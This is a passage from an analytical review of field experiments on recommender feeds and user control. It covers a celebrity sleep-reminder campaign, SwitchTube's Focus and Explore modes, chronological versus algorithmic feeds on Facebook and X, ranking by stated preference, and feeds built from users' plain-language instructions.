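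effect on those who got a reminder because of the campaign ≈ 14.75% / 0.1622 ≈ 91%

The researchers' own estimate, which uses a slightly different baseline, is 93%. Late-night use nearly doubled among the people whom the campaign reached.

In the eight weeks after the campaign and its bonus ended, late-night use was still between 3.6% and 6.9% higher in the treatment group. Total use remained about 1% higher for six weeks before the difference faded.

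#### How the recommender learned from the campaign

Luo and colleagues explain this as accidental exploration. A recommender system that underestimates somebody's interest in celebrities shows them few celebrity videos, so the little evidence it collects about that interest is too weak to change its estimate. The researchers call this an "inaction zone". The bonus put a celebrity video in front of people who would otherwise not have seen one. Their responses gave the system stronger evidence, and it recommended more videos of related kinds after the campaign ended.

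The feeds did change in roughly this way. Over the following eight weeks, games videos made up about 4.07% of recommendations in the treatment group and 3.92% in the control group, a relative difference of 3.9%. The shares of anime and sports also rose, while those of books, cars and farming fell. In general, the categories that gained the most were those that had appeared most often alongside celebrity videos in people's feeds before the experiment.

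The obvious rival explanation is advertising. Perhaps seeing a favourite actor made people keener on entertainment, and the app merely followed. To check this, Luo and colleagues split viewing into two parts:

videos played = videos recommended × share of recommended videos played

People became more likely to play recommended videos in almost every category, with no clear relation to how close the category was to celebrity entertainment. If the celebrities had worked as advertisements, the increase should have been largest in the closest categories. The researchers conclude that the system had also become better at picking videos within each category. They add that people didn't watch more live streams, which a different part of the app handles, so they hadn't simply grown fonder of the app.

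This explanation is plausible but less certain than the increase itself, which random assignment establishes. Nobody observed the recommender system updating its estimates. Celebrity videos gained only 0.6% in share after the campaign, much less than games, which is somewhat hard to explain if the system had learned that people liked celebrity videos. The time of day is also one of the inputs to the score, so people who stay up later may get a different mix of videos even if the system has learned nothing new. The theory also predicts that the system would learn most about people who had previously received a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates are consistent with this, but the differences between the groups are small enough to be due to chance.

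The content of the reminder matters too. For Kleinberg and colleagues, a good break has little appeal of its own, but this reminder was a very appealing one, a friendly message from a film star with another video at the next swipe. The experiment is therefore poor evidence against a plain "show more" button or a feed that ends. It does show that a platform can't assume a message about sleep will act as a break just because of what it says.

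Luo and colleagues say the new recommendations better matched what users wanted, judging by what users watched. They did not survey users about satisfaction, sleep or sense of control. The extra viewing could therefore be welcome or compulsive, as in the two-selves model, though the late hour gives some reason to suspect that some of it was compulsive.

The finding also matters for caps and buttons. If a platform adds a "show more" button but keeps training its ranking on engagement, the system may learn which videos make people press it. The button could then lose its effect even if users remained as thoughtful as on the first day. A trial with 30 people would be very unlikely to reveal this, because their behavior would barely affect a system that learns from millions of users.

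### Volunteers, dropouts and displaced time

The trials also differ in whom they recruited, whom they lost and what they could see:

| Trial | Who took part | Number at the start | Number with analysed logs | What the logs covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyngs and colleagues | Students who felt distracted by Facebook | 58 | 47 | Facebook in one laptop browser |
| Zhang and colleagues | Regular Twitter users | 51 | 31 | The Chirp app |
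| Luo and colleagues | Users whom the platform assigned at random | 200,000 | 200,000 | One short-video app |

The Oxford students had a reason to welcome help, and people who install one sec have presumably sought it out, so results from either group probably overstate what the same design would do for everybody. Several of the students thought their reaction would depend on whether they had chosen the restriction. The one who stayed on Facebook out of spite said she might have accepted the reminders if she had written them herself. This is a reason for caution about time limits that governments impose on teenagers, who may not want them. The short-video users hadn't asked for a sleep reminder either, but it isn't clear from their behaviour whether resentment played a part.

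At Oxford, most of the losses were technical. The extension failed on eight laptops, one student deactivated his Facebook account, and two others deleted the logging tool. Chirp's losses are harder to dismiss. Eight of the 51 recruits didn't finish, even though Zhang and colleagues paid $120 for all four weeks and held back $80 of it until the last week. Under a rule set before they looked at the data, the researchers then excluded 12 more who had used Chirp on fewer than three days in at least one of the four weeks. Some may have been light users, but anyone who avoided Chirp for a week because they hated that week's version would also have been excluded. The ratings therefore come from people who were willing to keep using every version.

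People often abandon such tools when they aren't paid to use them. Zhang and colleagues cite research on HabitLab, which offered interventions of varying difficulty. That research found that rotating between interventions made them more effective but also made more people quit. A design that works well for the 40% who keep it may do less good overall than a milder one that nearly everybody tolerates. Trials that report results only for those who stayed can't show which design does more good overall.

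It is also mostly unknown whether the saved time moves elsewhere. The best evidence comes from a more drastic experiment by the economist Hunt Allcott and others, described by Lyngs and colleagues, in which 580 people deactivated their Facebook accounts for four weeks while 1,081 kept theirs. Those who left didn't replace Facebook with other social media. They spent less time online overall, saw more of friends and family, watched more television, and reported higher well-being. They also used Facebook much less after the experiment ended.

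A hidden feed or a "show more" button may not have the same effect, because people can still use the rest of the app and often switch to the full version, as the Oxford students could on their phones. Chirp's logs wouldn't have recorded time in the official Twitter app, so the finding that total time stayed the same applies only to Chirp. In the short-video experiment, the extra late-night viewing could have replaced sleep or time that people would have spent on another app.

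## Switching between a focused and an exploratory mode

In the YouTube design sessions, how much control people wanted depended on why they were using YouTube, so any fixed design would suit the same person only some of the time. One mockup addressed this with a toggle between "fun" and "relevant" search results. Lukoff and colleagues extended the toggle to a whole app, SwitchTube, an Android viewer for YouTube videos. In 2023 they reported a field experiment in which 46 people in the United States used it for three weeks.

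The researchers had planned to build versions with low, medium and high control and see which level worked best. The design sessions led them to build two contrasting versions instead, Explore and Focus, along with a Switch version that let users move between them.

### Explore, Focus and the toggle

| Part of the app | Explore | Focus |
|---|---|---|
| Home page | Endless recommendations | Search first, with recommendations hidden unless the user turns on a category |
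| Search | Adds the word "viral" to whatever the user types | Gives YouTube's usual results |
| Video player | Shows related videos and plays the next one automatically | Has no related videos and no autoplay |

Explore was meant to distract people from what they had come for. The researchers tried adding "funny", "entertaining" and "creative" to searches, but chose "viral" because it brought up the most tempting results.

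Lukoff and colleagues call the Switch version an adaptable commitment interface. A user who chooses Focus commits to avoiding recommendations but can cancel the commitment with one tap on the toggle. The researchers admit that a commitment with no penalty for backing out sounds like a paradox. They wanted to know whether people would use the toggle to suit their needs or to give in to temptation.

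The participants came from the survey of 606 YouTube users, and all of them were trying to take more control over their time on YouTube or planned to start within a month. They were also heavy users, whose median estimate of their time in YouTube's phone app was 87 minutes a day. To balance the order, some people started with a week of Explore and others with a week of Focus, and then they swapped. Everyone used the Switch version in the third week.

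### Ratings and viewing

The researchers averaged the 1-to-7 ratings that each person gave each version after using it. These are the medians, along with medians from the logs:

| Measure | Switch | Focus | Explore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sense of agency | 5.4 | 5.0 | 4.1 |
| Satisfaction | 5.3 | 4.8 | 4.2 |
| Goal alignment | 5.3 | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Minutes in the app per week | 107 | 145 | 117 |
| Videos started per week | 11 | 11 | 16.5 |
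| Minutes per video started | 9.1 | 10.6 | 6.6 |
| Searches per week | 4.5 | 10 | 5.5 |
| Share of time spent browsing | 38% | 46% | 49% |

Switch beat Explore on all three ratings, with p-values of 0.001 or less. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the versions were equal.) Focus beat Explore on satisfaction (p = 0.016) and goal alignment (p = 0.012). Switch beat Focus on satisfaction (p = 0.037). It also scored higher than Focus on agency (p = 0.059) and goal alignment (p = 0.085), but those p-values are above the usual threshold of 0.05.

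The paper reports p = 0.14 for the difference in agency between Focus and Explore, which would not be significant. This is probably a misprint for 0.014. The test statistic for agency (Z = 2.71) lies between those for satisfaction (Z = 2.66, p = 0.016) and goal alignment (Z = 2.74, p = 0.012) for the same two versions, so its p-value should too. The paper's discussion also treats the difference in agency as significant.

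The evidence that Switch did better than Focus is weak. The researchers corrected for the three comparisons within each rating, but correcting for all nine would raise the p-value from 0.037 to about 0.11. That correction would be strict, because the three ratings tend to move together. Switch also led Focus by 0.4 or 0.5 points on each rating. The toggle may well have helped a little, but 46 people were too few to establish it.

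Focus scored higher than Explore on both satisfaction and goal alignment. The satisfaction result contradicted one of the predictions that Lukoff and colleagues had registered in advance. They expected people to find Explore more satisfying because recommendations offer quick pleasure even when they get in the way of longer-term goals.

They were also surprised that people spent more time in Focus than in Explore. The logs show that people started more videos in Explore but gave up on them sooner, while in Focus they searched for what they wanted and stayed with it, which may explain the difference. One participant followed a 15-minute yoga video with another in Focus, but went from a relaxation video to a celebrity cooking challenge to a hip-hop hit in Explore. Another participant said it was easier to feel "satiated" in Focus.

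People may have made the best use of their time in Switch. Rough estimates from multiplying the medians suggest that they spent about 41 minutes a week looking for something to watch in Switch, compared with 57 in Explore. They spent slightly more time watching in Switch, even though they used it for fewer minutes overall.

### Why people switched

Participants changed modes a median of 8.5 times during their week with the toggle. From interviews and written answers, the researchers identified four reasons.

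Some of the switching came from curiosity about the app. When people first opened the Switch version, they flipped back and forth to see how the modes differed, although they had already used each for a week. This early switching raised the count and would presumably have stopped before long.

People also became curious about new content. One participant mostly stayed in Focus but occasionally checked Explore, where they learned that the singer The Weeknd had released a new song. Many respondents to the earlier survey had also wanted new or diverse videos.

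The third reason, as expected from the design sessions, was that people chose a mode to suit the visit, such as Focus for a flat tyre and Explore for entertainment. Late at night, one man wanted to watch videos about new versions of Monopoly with his family. He found searching too much effort, so he was happy to scroll.

The researchers hadn't anticipated the last reason. People often began in Focus, searched for a video, and turned on Explore once they had found it, so that the related videos were about the subject they had chosen. A person who wanted to learn cake decorating could find a cake video without first seeing a home page full of celebrities, and then browse more cake videos. The user sets the direction first, as with the Watch Later list and playlists, which people in the YouTube survey also liked.

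Lukoff and colleagues think the toggle worked because Focus kept temptations off the screen, as the two-selves model suggests. They cite psychological research in which people with good self-control mostly avoid temptations rather than use willpower to resist them. But the ratings are averages over a week, so they don't show how people felt after sessions in which they left Focus. If people were unhappy with those sessions, the toggle would have failed them when they most needed a commitment, even though the weekly average was high.

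Some of the benefit may also have come from merely having the toggle. One participant said, "Even if you don't use it, having the option is always good." In the slider experiment by Hsu and colleagues, people who left their slider alone felt more in control but didn't enjoy the feed more, so merely having the toggle could more easily explain part of the agency rating than part of the satisfaction rating.

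### How much the experiment can show

The biggest problem with the toggle's results is the order of the weeks. Lukoff and colleagues put the Switch version last so that participants would know both modes before choosing between them. But by then, participants had used the app for two weeks, one without recommendations and one with a worse search, so they may have welcomed the toggle more than a newcomer would. The fixed order could equally have worked against Switch if people were getting bored. Giving a random half of the participants the Switch version first would have helped to show whether the order affected the results.

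The comparison between Focus and Explore doesn't have this problem, but Explore was a weak baseline because the researchers had deliberately made its search worse. One participant said he felt he had no control in Explore because he couldn't find the Spanish-language music videos he was looking for, which was largely a complaint about the search. Focus also differed from Explore in its home page, related videos and autoplay, so the experiment can't show how much the recommendations mattered.

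Those recommendations were not personalised, either. YouTube doesn't readily give outside developers access to people's viewing histories, so SwitchTube showed the most popular videos in the country. Like the trending tweets in Chirp, these are easier to do without than personal recommendations. Lukoff and colleagues expect that personalised recommendations would have made Explore more satisfying and worse for people's goals, as they had originally predicted. They would probably also have increased the time people spent in Explore. The finding that Focus took up more time therefore says little about what would happen on YouTube itself. (YouTube also limited the app's requests for data so tightly that the researchers had to pay for search results from another Google service.)

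Everyone in the sample wanted to change how they used YouTube, so the sample was favourable to the idea. The researchers also disqualified anyone who used a version on fewer than three days of the week assigned to it, or for less than 30 minutes in total. As with Chirp, this would have removed people who disliked one version enough to avoid it.

Nobody measured how long participants spent on YouTube during the experiment. They estimated that they had been spending about 609 minutes a week in YouTube's phone app beforehand, while even Focus took up only 145 minutes a week. People may have used Focus in place of YouTube and treated Explore as a poor copy of it, which would make Focus look more time-consuming than it was. The experiment also didn't include the ordinary YouTube app, so it can't show that the Switch version is better than what people already have.

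### Does the freedom to switch weaken the limit?

SwitchTube can't show whether an easy exit makes a restriction save less time, because Focus didn't save any. A field experiment on Facebook by Holzer at the University of Neuchâtel is more informative. It compared two "newsfeed diets" among 138 users. The strict diet automatically cut the feed to a minimum, while the self-regulated diet cut it and then let people manage what was in it. Time on Facebook fell by 64% with the strict diet and by 39% with the self-regulated one.

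The self-regulated version, which let people adjust the feed, reduced time on Facebook by about three fifths as much as the strict version. The strict version looks better for somebody who just wants to spend less time on Facebook, but the extra time in the self-regulated version may have been worthwhile for somebody who uses the feed to keep up with friends. The time figures can't show whether it was.

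### Broad or narrow film recommendations

A switch between modes can also change how adventurous the recommendations are, without hiding anything. Sun, Akella and colleagues (2023) tested this on MovieLens in *Interactive Content Diversity and User Exploration in Online Movie Recommenders*. They first interviewed 17 active users. Of the 16 who answered a question about "pigeonholing", meaning recommendations too similar to what a person has already seen, 12 had experienced it. Most of those who expressed an opinion didn't mind, because narrow recommendations are useful when you know what you're in the mood for.

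The six-week experiment involved 1,859 active users. One group got a row of broad recommendations at the top of the home page. Another got a similar row with a slider to choose one of five levels of diversity, and a third kept the ordinary site. The system sorted all films into 24 clusters, using tags that describe each film. At level 1 it recommended films from five similar clusters, and each further level added about five more. At level 5, a page of 24 films contained one from every cluster.

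Users rarely moved the slider. Those with varied tastes moved it 0.93 times on average, and those with narrower tastes 0.67 times, over a period in which they logged in roughly eight to twelve times a month. In a regression on the survey answers, people with the slider were also less satisfied than those with the fixed row. Sun and colleagues conclude that people would rather be given a diverse list than work out what they like by adjusting a slider.

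That may be right, but the experiment doesn't isolate the slider's effect. The fixed row was always at level 5, while the slider started at level 3 and most people left it there, so the two groups mainly differed in how broad their recommendations were. The average satisfaction scores were also close, at 3.66 and 3.61 out of 5 for users with varied tastes and 3.44 and 3.32 for the others. The slider went back to level 3 at every login, so anyone who preferred level 5 had to set it again each time, which few people would bother to do for a list of films.

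An earlier MovieLens study found more interest in a persistent setting. *Letting Users Choose Recommender Algorithms* (Ekstrand, Kluver and colleagues, 2015) reported on 3,005 existing users who could choose between four recommendation algorithms on the site. Of these, 24.9% switched at least once, and 72% of those who switched ended up with a different algorithm from the one they had started with. The median person who switched made three changes, the last within 18 hours of first using the new site, and 63% of those who switched made all their changes in a single session.

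These people were looking for the algorithm they liked best, and once they found it they left the setting alone. SwitchTube's participants seem to have used the toggle whenever their purpose changed. But they had it for only a week, and some of their 8.5 switches came from the same kind of early experimenting. A trial of several months could show whether people keep switching or settle in one mode, which in the case of Explore would leave them with an ordinary endless feed.

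Total counts of switches can mislead, too. Ekstrand and colleagues recorded 11,423 changes of algorithm, and a single user made 7,296 of them.

### A toggle between personalised and diverse lists

Slokom and Bellogin (2026), in *Beyond Centralization*, gave 22 people a film recommender with a toggle between two modes. One ranked films by the user's tastes, and the other filled 60% of the list with films from diverse genres and 40% with personalised picks. The system also kept each person's viewing history on their own device, which was the project's main technical aim. Over 53 days, people clicked on 65.37% of the recommendations in the personalised mode and 62.07% in the diverse one. They rated their satisfaction at 3.93 out of 5.

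The researchers take the click rates as evidence that users prefer personalisation when they have a choice, but the difference is too small to support this. Even if the study's 1,867 recommendations were evenly divided between the modes and every click were independent, a gap of this size would arise by chance about one time in seven. The real uncertainty is larger because the clicks came from only 22 people.

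Clicks are also an odd way to judge a toggle, because a person might choose the diverse mode to see what else exists, click on fewer films, and still be glad to have looked. The time people spent in each mode, and whether they went back to it, would be better evidence of which one they preferred. The study had no group without the toggle, so the satisfaction score can't show that the toggle made anyone happier.

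Slokom and Bellogin also report 248 settings changes as a sign that people used their controls actively. That is about 11 per person, or one and a half a week. The count includes every kind of setting, even display options, so it isn't comparable to the 8.5 switches a week in SwitchTube.

### Letting the app choose the mode

If people don't use a slider, perhaps the app should adjust it for them. *Robust and continuous machine learning of usage habits to adapt digital interfaces* (2025) cites research in which users often failed to configure their interfaces themselves, and argues that system help would be desirable because habits change. Lukoff and colleagues (2021) cite a more mixed finding, that expert users prefer to customise an interface with a toggle while other users prefer the system to adapt it for them.

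The SwitchTube paper calls an app that changes modes by itself an *adaptive* commitment interface, as opposed to an adaptable one. Such an app has to guess what the user wants. *A Survey on Intent-aware Recommender Systems* (2024) notes that a person's intent is hard to guess when they arrive and can change between visits or even during one. Many services avoid guessing by putting several lists on the home page, each for a different possible purpose. This works well enough for a shop, but on YouTube it would show the tempting videos again to someone who came to learn how to fix a tyre.

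How sure should the app be before it hides recommendations? Suppose that p is the probability that the user came for something specific, a is the cost of hiding recommendations from someone who wanted them, and b is the cost of showing them to someone who didn't. Then hiding them is better on average if:

p × b > (1 − p) × a, or equivalently p > a / (a + b)

With a toggle, a user can bring back a wrongly hidden list of recommendations with one tap. Suppose that showing the list to somebody who came for something specific is four times as bad as hiding it from somebody who wants to browse (an invented ratio). The app should then open in Focus whenever there is more than a 20% chance that the user came for something specific. Without a toggle, somebody who wants to relax is stuck with a search bar. If that makes the two mistakes equally bad, the threshold rises to 50%. So automatic switching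 works better alongside a manual toggle than as a replacement for it, and an app that can't predict much should usually start with search.

The answer also depends on who sets these values. A platform that cares only about watch time loses nothing when a user gets distracted, so it would set b to zero and, under this rule, never hide anything.

Lukoff and colleagues suggest a cautious first step that follows what their participants did by hand. The app would always open in Focus and wait for a search. A query such as "flat tire" would keep it there, while "standup comedy" would switch it to Explore. A search is stronger evidence of what the user wants than the time of day or past viewing. The app would still make mistakes, for instance by switching to Explore for someone who wants to watch one comedy routine and go to bed.

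Predictions from past viewing have a more basic problem, because people don't always want what they end up watching. If somebody searches for a tutorial and then watches comedy for an hour, the log doesn't record whether they changed their mind or got distracted. A system trained on such sessions could learn to predict that people who search for tutorials want comedy, and switch them to Explore sooner next time.

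One solution is to ask users what they intend to do. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025) developed an assistant that compares a user's stated intention with what is on the screen, and intervenes when the user drifts from that intention. Stating an intention first is reasonable before an afternoon of work, but it is tiresome for someone who only wants to watch a three-minute video.

Another approach is to infer people's goals and let them correct the result. In *What Are You Really Trying to Do?* (2026), a system called Tempo inferred what 14 people were striving for from a week of screenshots of their computers. The participants rated the accuracy of its descriptions at 1.25 on average, on a scale from −3 to +3, and 80% of the ratings were 1 or higher. They could also edit the descriptions. This is encouraging for long-term goals such as learning Spanish, but an app can't infer from that goal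 whether somebody wants a lesson or a rest tonight. The approach also requires a record of everything on people's screens, which is a lot of private data to give up when they could choose a mode with one tap.

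## Changing the ranking objective or letting users set it

Researchers have also tried changing the ranking objective, which caps, buttons and SwitchTube's Focus mode leave unchanged. They have ordered posts by date, ranked them by what users say they want, and let users write the ranking criteria.

### Chronological feeds that researchers assigned

The largest experiment took place on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) compared users whose feeds showed the newest posts first with users who kept the usual algorithm. About 40,000 people volunteered after seeing invitations in their feeds, according to the news report *Social media use falls if algorithm-based feeds removed, study finds* (2023).

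People with the chronological feed spent substantially less time on both platforms and were less active there. They also saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook they saw less uncivil language and more posts from politically moderate friends. Their political attitudes didn't change significantly over three months.

Engineers had tuned the old ranking for engagement, so one would expect time spent to fall without it. The fall doesn't show whether people missed the old feed or were glad to be rid of it, because the main results concern behaviour, content and politics rather than satisfaction.

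X lets users choose between the two kinds of feed, so researchers could run a similar experiment without the company's help. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment, which took place in the summer of 2023. The researchers randomly assigned American users to the algorithmic "For you" feed or to the "Following" feed, which showed posts from followed accounts in date order. They paid people to stay on their assigned feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 finished. About 85% said they had kept to it always or most of the time.

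Before the experiment, 76% of participants had used the algorithmic feed, which was X's default, and 24% had used the chronological one. Gauthier and colleagues could therefore compare people who lost the algorithm with people who gained it:

| Feed before | Feed during the experiment | Used X at least as much as before |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | Algorithmic | 80.5% |
| Algorithmic | Chronological | 78.9% |
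| Chronological | Chronological | 76.8% |
| Chronological | Algorithmic | 82.1% |

Removing the algorithm changed use by only 1.6 percentage points, which could easily be chance, while adding it changed use by 5.2 points, which is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.024). People reported their own use, so a moderate change in minutes could fail to show up in these figures.

Some participants also ran a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds:

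| Posts in the feed | Chronological | Algorithmic |
|---|---|---|
| Median number of likes | 40 | 933 |
| From news outlets | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |
| About politics | 46.5% | 50.2% |

The chronological feed was slightly less political than the algorithmic one on X, but more political on Facebook and Instagram. The effect of date order on what people see depends on the platform, because it removes the effects of that platform's ranking.

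Neither switch had a significant effect on well-being, which the researchers measured with questions about life satisfaction. But few people would rate their life differently because posts appeared in a different order, so this result is weak evidence about whether they liked the feed.

### Choosing a chronological feed is different

In both experiments, the researchers chose which feed each user saw. A user randomly assigned a feed in date order has no more control than before, and may have less. The results therefore show how date order affects people, but not whether it helps those who want it.

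Those who had chosen the chronological feed on X differed somewhat from the others. More of them had been to college (63% against 56%) and more used X for hard news (73% against 68%). Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that these users may also differ in ways the survey didn't measure, such as a stronger desire for control. They have probably also taken more care over whom they follow, since the quality of a chronological feed depends on those accounts.

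These people had chosen date order over the algorithmic feed, but they used X more when the researchers switched the algorithm on (last two rows of the first table). Their scrolling therefore suggests a different preference from their settings. The same conflict appeared among people who limited their own apps in the experiment by Allcott and colleagues. People who choose date order themselves may be using it as a commitment device, which isn't true of people whom researchers assign to it.

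A trial could separate the effect of choosing a feed from the effect of the feed itself. Researchers would ask everyone which feed they wanted, give a random half of them that feed, and assign the rest a feed at random. They could then compare people who wanted and got the same feed, some by choice and others by random assignment. Without such a trial, it's hard to predict the effects of laws that entitle users to a non-personalised feed.

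Switching the algorithm off also doesn't undo its earlier effects. People who moved to the algorithmic feed started following more conservative activists, and their views on policy and current events shifted to the right by 0.12 standard deviations. Their chronological feeds then had 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had stayed on the chronological setting. A user who switches back therefore still sees posts from accounts that the algorithm helped to pick. Switching from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect on opinions.

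### What users may lose when personalisation weakens

Ordering by date also discards the useful part of a ranking, which is finding things that suit a particular person. Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, estimated how much this matters on Netflix. They fitted a model of viewing choices to data on two million American users and about 7,000 titles. Then they simulated what people would watch with other recommender systems:

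| Recommender system | Change in engagement | Change in concentration |
|---|---|---|
| An older method of personalising | −4% | +37.5% |
| The same popular titles for everyone | −12% | +42.5% |
| Random titles | −16% | −2.5% |

Engagement here is the chance that a user watches something on a given day. Concentration is the sum of the squares of each title's share of viewing. It is 0.25 if four titles have a quarter each (4 × 0.25²), and 0.52 if one has 70% and the other three have 10% each (0.7² + 3 × 0.1²). With a list of popular titles, people would watch less often, and more of their viewing would go to the same few titles.

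The model also separates the reasons people watch what Netflix recommends, by comparing users who get a recommendation with average users who don't. About 51% of the difference in viewing arises because Netflix picks people who were already more likely to watch that title, and about 42% because those people respond more strongly to seeing it. Merely putting the title on the screen accounts for the other 7%. Moderately popular titles gain most from this targeting, so viewers would mainly lose fairly popular films that suit them and that they wouldn't have found alone.

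These are simulations, although the researchers checked the model against an experiment with about a million users in each of eight groups, and its predicted shifts in viewing had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual shifts. Five of the six authors worked for Netflix and the sixth was a paid contractor. They decline to make precise claims about the benefit to users, which is sensible because some of the lost 12% could be time that people would rather have spent sleeping. The figure also isn't a forecast for chronological feeds, because a list of popular titles isn't personalised, while a feed of followed accounts still reflects each user's choice of whom to follow.

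### Ranking by stated preference

A platform could keep personalising feeds but rank for something other than engagement. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on 806 Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the engagement ranking would have shown each person, covering the screen so the person couldn't read them yet. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then read all the tweets in mixed order and said for each one whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it.

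Overall, readers wanted the algorithm's tweets slightly more than the latest ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they wanted its political tweets less than the latest political tweets, by 0.18. The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger (0.47) and made readers angrier (0.27), though also a little happier (0.12). Twitter's own experiments had found that people stay on the site longer with the engagement ranking than with date order. Milli and colleagues therefore conclude that the engagement ranking fits what people do better than what they say they want, especially in politics.

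They then built a third feed from the answers. Each tweet got 1 point for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and the ten highest-scoring tweets went into the feed, with ties broken at random. If somebody said yes to eight tweets, no to five and was indifferent to seven, their feed would contain the eight plus two of the seven. The tweets in this feed were less angry and less partisan than those in the engagement ranking, and they made readers happier.

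The feed also contained more tweets that people wanted, but that is true by construction and isn't a finding. Nobody used the feed, so the study can't show how long people would have stayed or whether they would have been satisfied after a month. The sample was also younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users in general.

No platform can ask about every post, but it can predict the answers from a small number of surveys. In terms of the value model, it would add one more prediction:

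score = (w₁ × chance of a like) + (w₂ × chance of a reply) + (w₃ × chance of "yes, show me posts like this")

Milli and colleagues report on a workshop of 18 experts from seven large platforms, who agreed that many platforms already use such predictions and that these predictions can improve retention. So a company can adopt a better objective without necessarily losing users, although the experts and the researchers seem to agree that engagement still dominates.

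Lowering a weight might help too. *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the self-reported values of 715 American X users with the values expressed by posts in their feeds. Posts from followed accounts matched users' values fairly well (an average correlation of 0.30). Among those posts, the algorithm tended to promote the ones that matched less well (−0.15).

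Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are the cause. People mostly like and repost what they agree with, but they also reply to argue, and X has counted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. Someone who argues with a post may therefore be shown more posts to argue with. The theory is plausible, but it is based on 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, and the researchers say it still needs a causal test. If it's right, a company could help many users by cutting w₂, the weight on predicted replies, without asking them anything.

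Researchers can change the ranking of a live feed themselves. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes a ten-day experiment on X with 1,256 people before the 2024 US election. A browser extension intercepted each person's feed, a language model scored political posts for anti-democratic content, and the extension moved those posts up or down. People who saw fewer anti-democratic posts felt less hostile to the other party and, for a while, less angry and sad. But an extension that only reorders posts is limited to those the platform has sent. If X chose those posts by engagement, the new ranking can only reorder posts that were already likely to get engagement. An extension can also insert other posts, but researchers first have to find or write suitable ones.

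### From a sentence to a ranking

In all these experiments, someone other than the user chose the objective. *Improving social media for democratic discourse* (Cheng, Farzmahdi and colleagues, 2026), a white paper, proposes that people should instead instruct their feeds in plain language, as some commercial platforms now allow. It does not report a trial. Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) built such a system for posts from Bluesky, a social network similar to Twitter, and describe each step in *Social Media Feed Elicitation*.

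Suppose a user types "less outrage, more local news". This leaves nearly everything open, so a large language model interviews the user, one question at a time. It first asks about the purpose of the feed, such as whether the user wants to keep informed or find things to do. It then asks about topics, such as which town counts as local, followed by tone and quality, such as whether an angry post about a real council decision counts as outrage. After each answer, the user marks the preference as mild, ordinary or essential.

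The model then turns the conversation into written scoring criteria. These describe the best posts, which should score between 0.8 and 1, and several lower grades, down to posts that should score 0. The user can correct the criteria before the system uses them.

A broad filter first removes posts that are clearly irrelevant or that the user has ruled out. Popowski and colleagues made this a separate step because posts on forbidden topics could otherwise score well by meeting all the other criteria. The language model then scores the remaining posts against the criteria, and the feed shows them in order of score, without using likes or watch time.

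The first result will often be wrong in some way that the user notices only on seeing it. Here is an invented example:

| Post | Filter | First score | Score after a correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The county bridge closes on Monday, with a link to the notice | Keeps | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| A café shows off its new sign | Keeps | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| A furious parent gives the date of a hearing on a school closure | Keeps | 0.1 | 0.7 |
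| A viral insult about a national politician | Removes | – | – |

The furious parent's post ranks last because the user asked for less outrage. But the user would have wanted to know about the hearing, so they add that anger is fine if a post contains something they can act on, and this one moves up to second place. A slider labelled "outrage" could not have made this distinction, because it depends on what the anger is about.

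### How well the systems worked

Popowski and colleagues tested the interview on 400 Americans. Everyone first wrote a description of a feed they would like. A random half then went through the interview, while the others wrote a second description using a list of things to consider, including the purpose of the feed, how they wanted to feel and what they wanted to avoid. The system built one feed from each of a person's two descriptions, using a fixed collection of up to 20,000 posts. Participants then compared the top twenty posts of each feed, in a layout that didn't show which description each feed came from.

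| How people made their second feed | Preferred the second feed | No preference | Preferred the first feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | 48% | 23% | 29% |
| Writing with a list of hints | 33% | 37% | 28% |

The questions themselves seem to have helped, rather than just the chance to try again, because the second group got hints and a second try and showed no clear improvement. People approved of 56% of the posts in the interview feed and disliked 22%, compared with 50% and 28% in the feed from their first description. One participant had asked for news about "my community", and the interviewer found out that this meant northeast Ohio. The participant then got more local items and fewer irrelevant weather alerts.

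This is a modest gain, and more than a quarter of those interviewed preferred the feed from their own first attempt. They judged the feeds in a single session of about 40 minutes, as part of a paid task, so the result doesn't show whether they would have opened the feed again the next day.

*Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes a browser extension designed to let people correct their recommendations as part of ordinary viewing. It works on YouTube Shorts, YouTube's feed of short videos, and lets people write preferences for what to "See More" of or "Avoid". When it is unclear whether a video fits a preference, the extension prompts the viewer to decide and uses the answer to revise its criteria. It removes videos that match an "Avoid" preference before the viewer reaches them.

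If fewer than 6% of the videos over two days match a user's preference, Compass opens a background tab, searches for suitable videos, and watches and likes them as if it were the user, so that YouTube's algorithm will recommend more. If that doesn't work, it inserts matching videos directly. The software has to fake engagement because YouTube gives so little weight to what users say they want.

Fifteen people, most of them young, used Shorts on a computer for up to five half-hour sessions over ten days. Eight had Compass, and seven had a simpler version in which they could state the same preferences but had to open a separate page to revise them or realign the feed:

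| Average per person | Compass | Simpler version |
|---|---|---|
| Revisions to preferences | 11.5 | 0.14 |
| Share of videos matching "See More" preferences | 49.3% | 20.3% |
| Share of watch time on those videos | 58.7% | 21.0% |
| Felt control over the feed | 5.28 | 4.19 |

The first three differences are large enough to be convincing even with 15 people. The seven people with the simpler version made one revision in total, and one of them forgot that the tool existed. The difference in felt control is less certain. Of the four ratings, it was the only one that differed clearly (p = 0.032), and a strict correction for four comparisons would raise the p-value to about 0.13. But unlike most studies of felt control, Compass has evidence that the feed changed in the direction people asked for.

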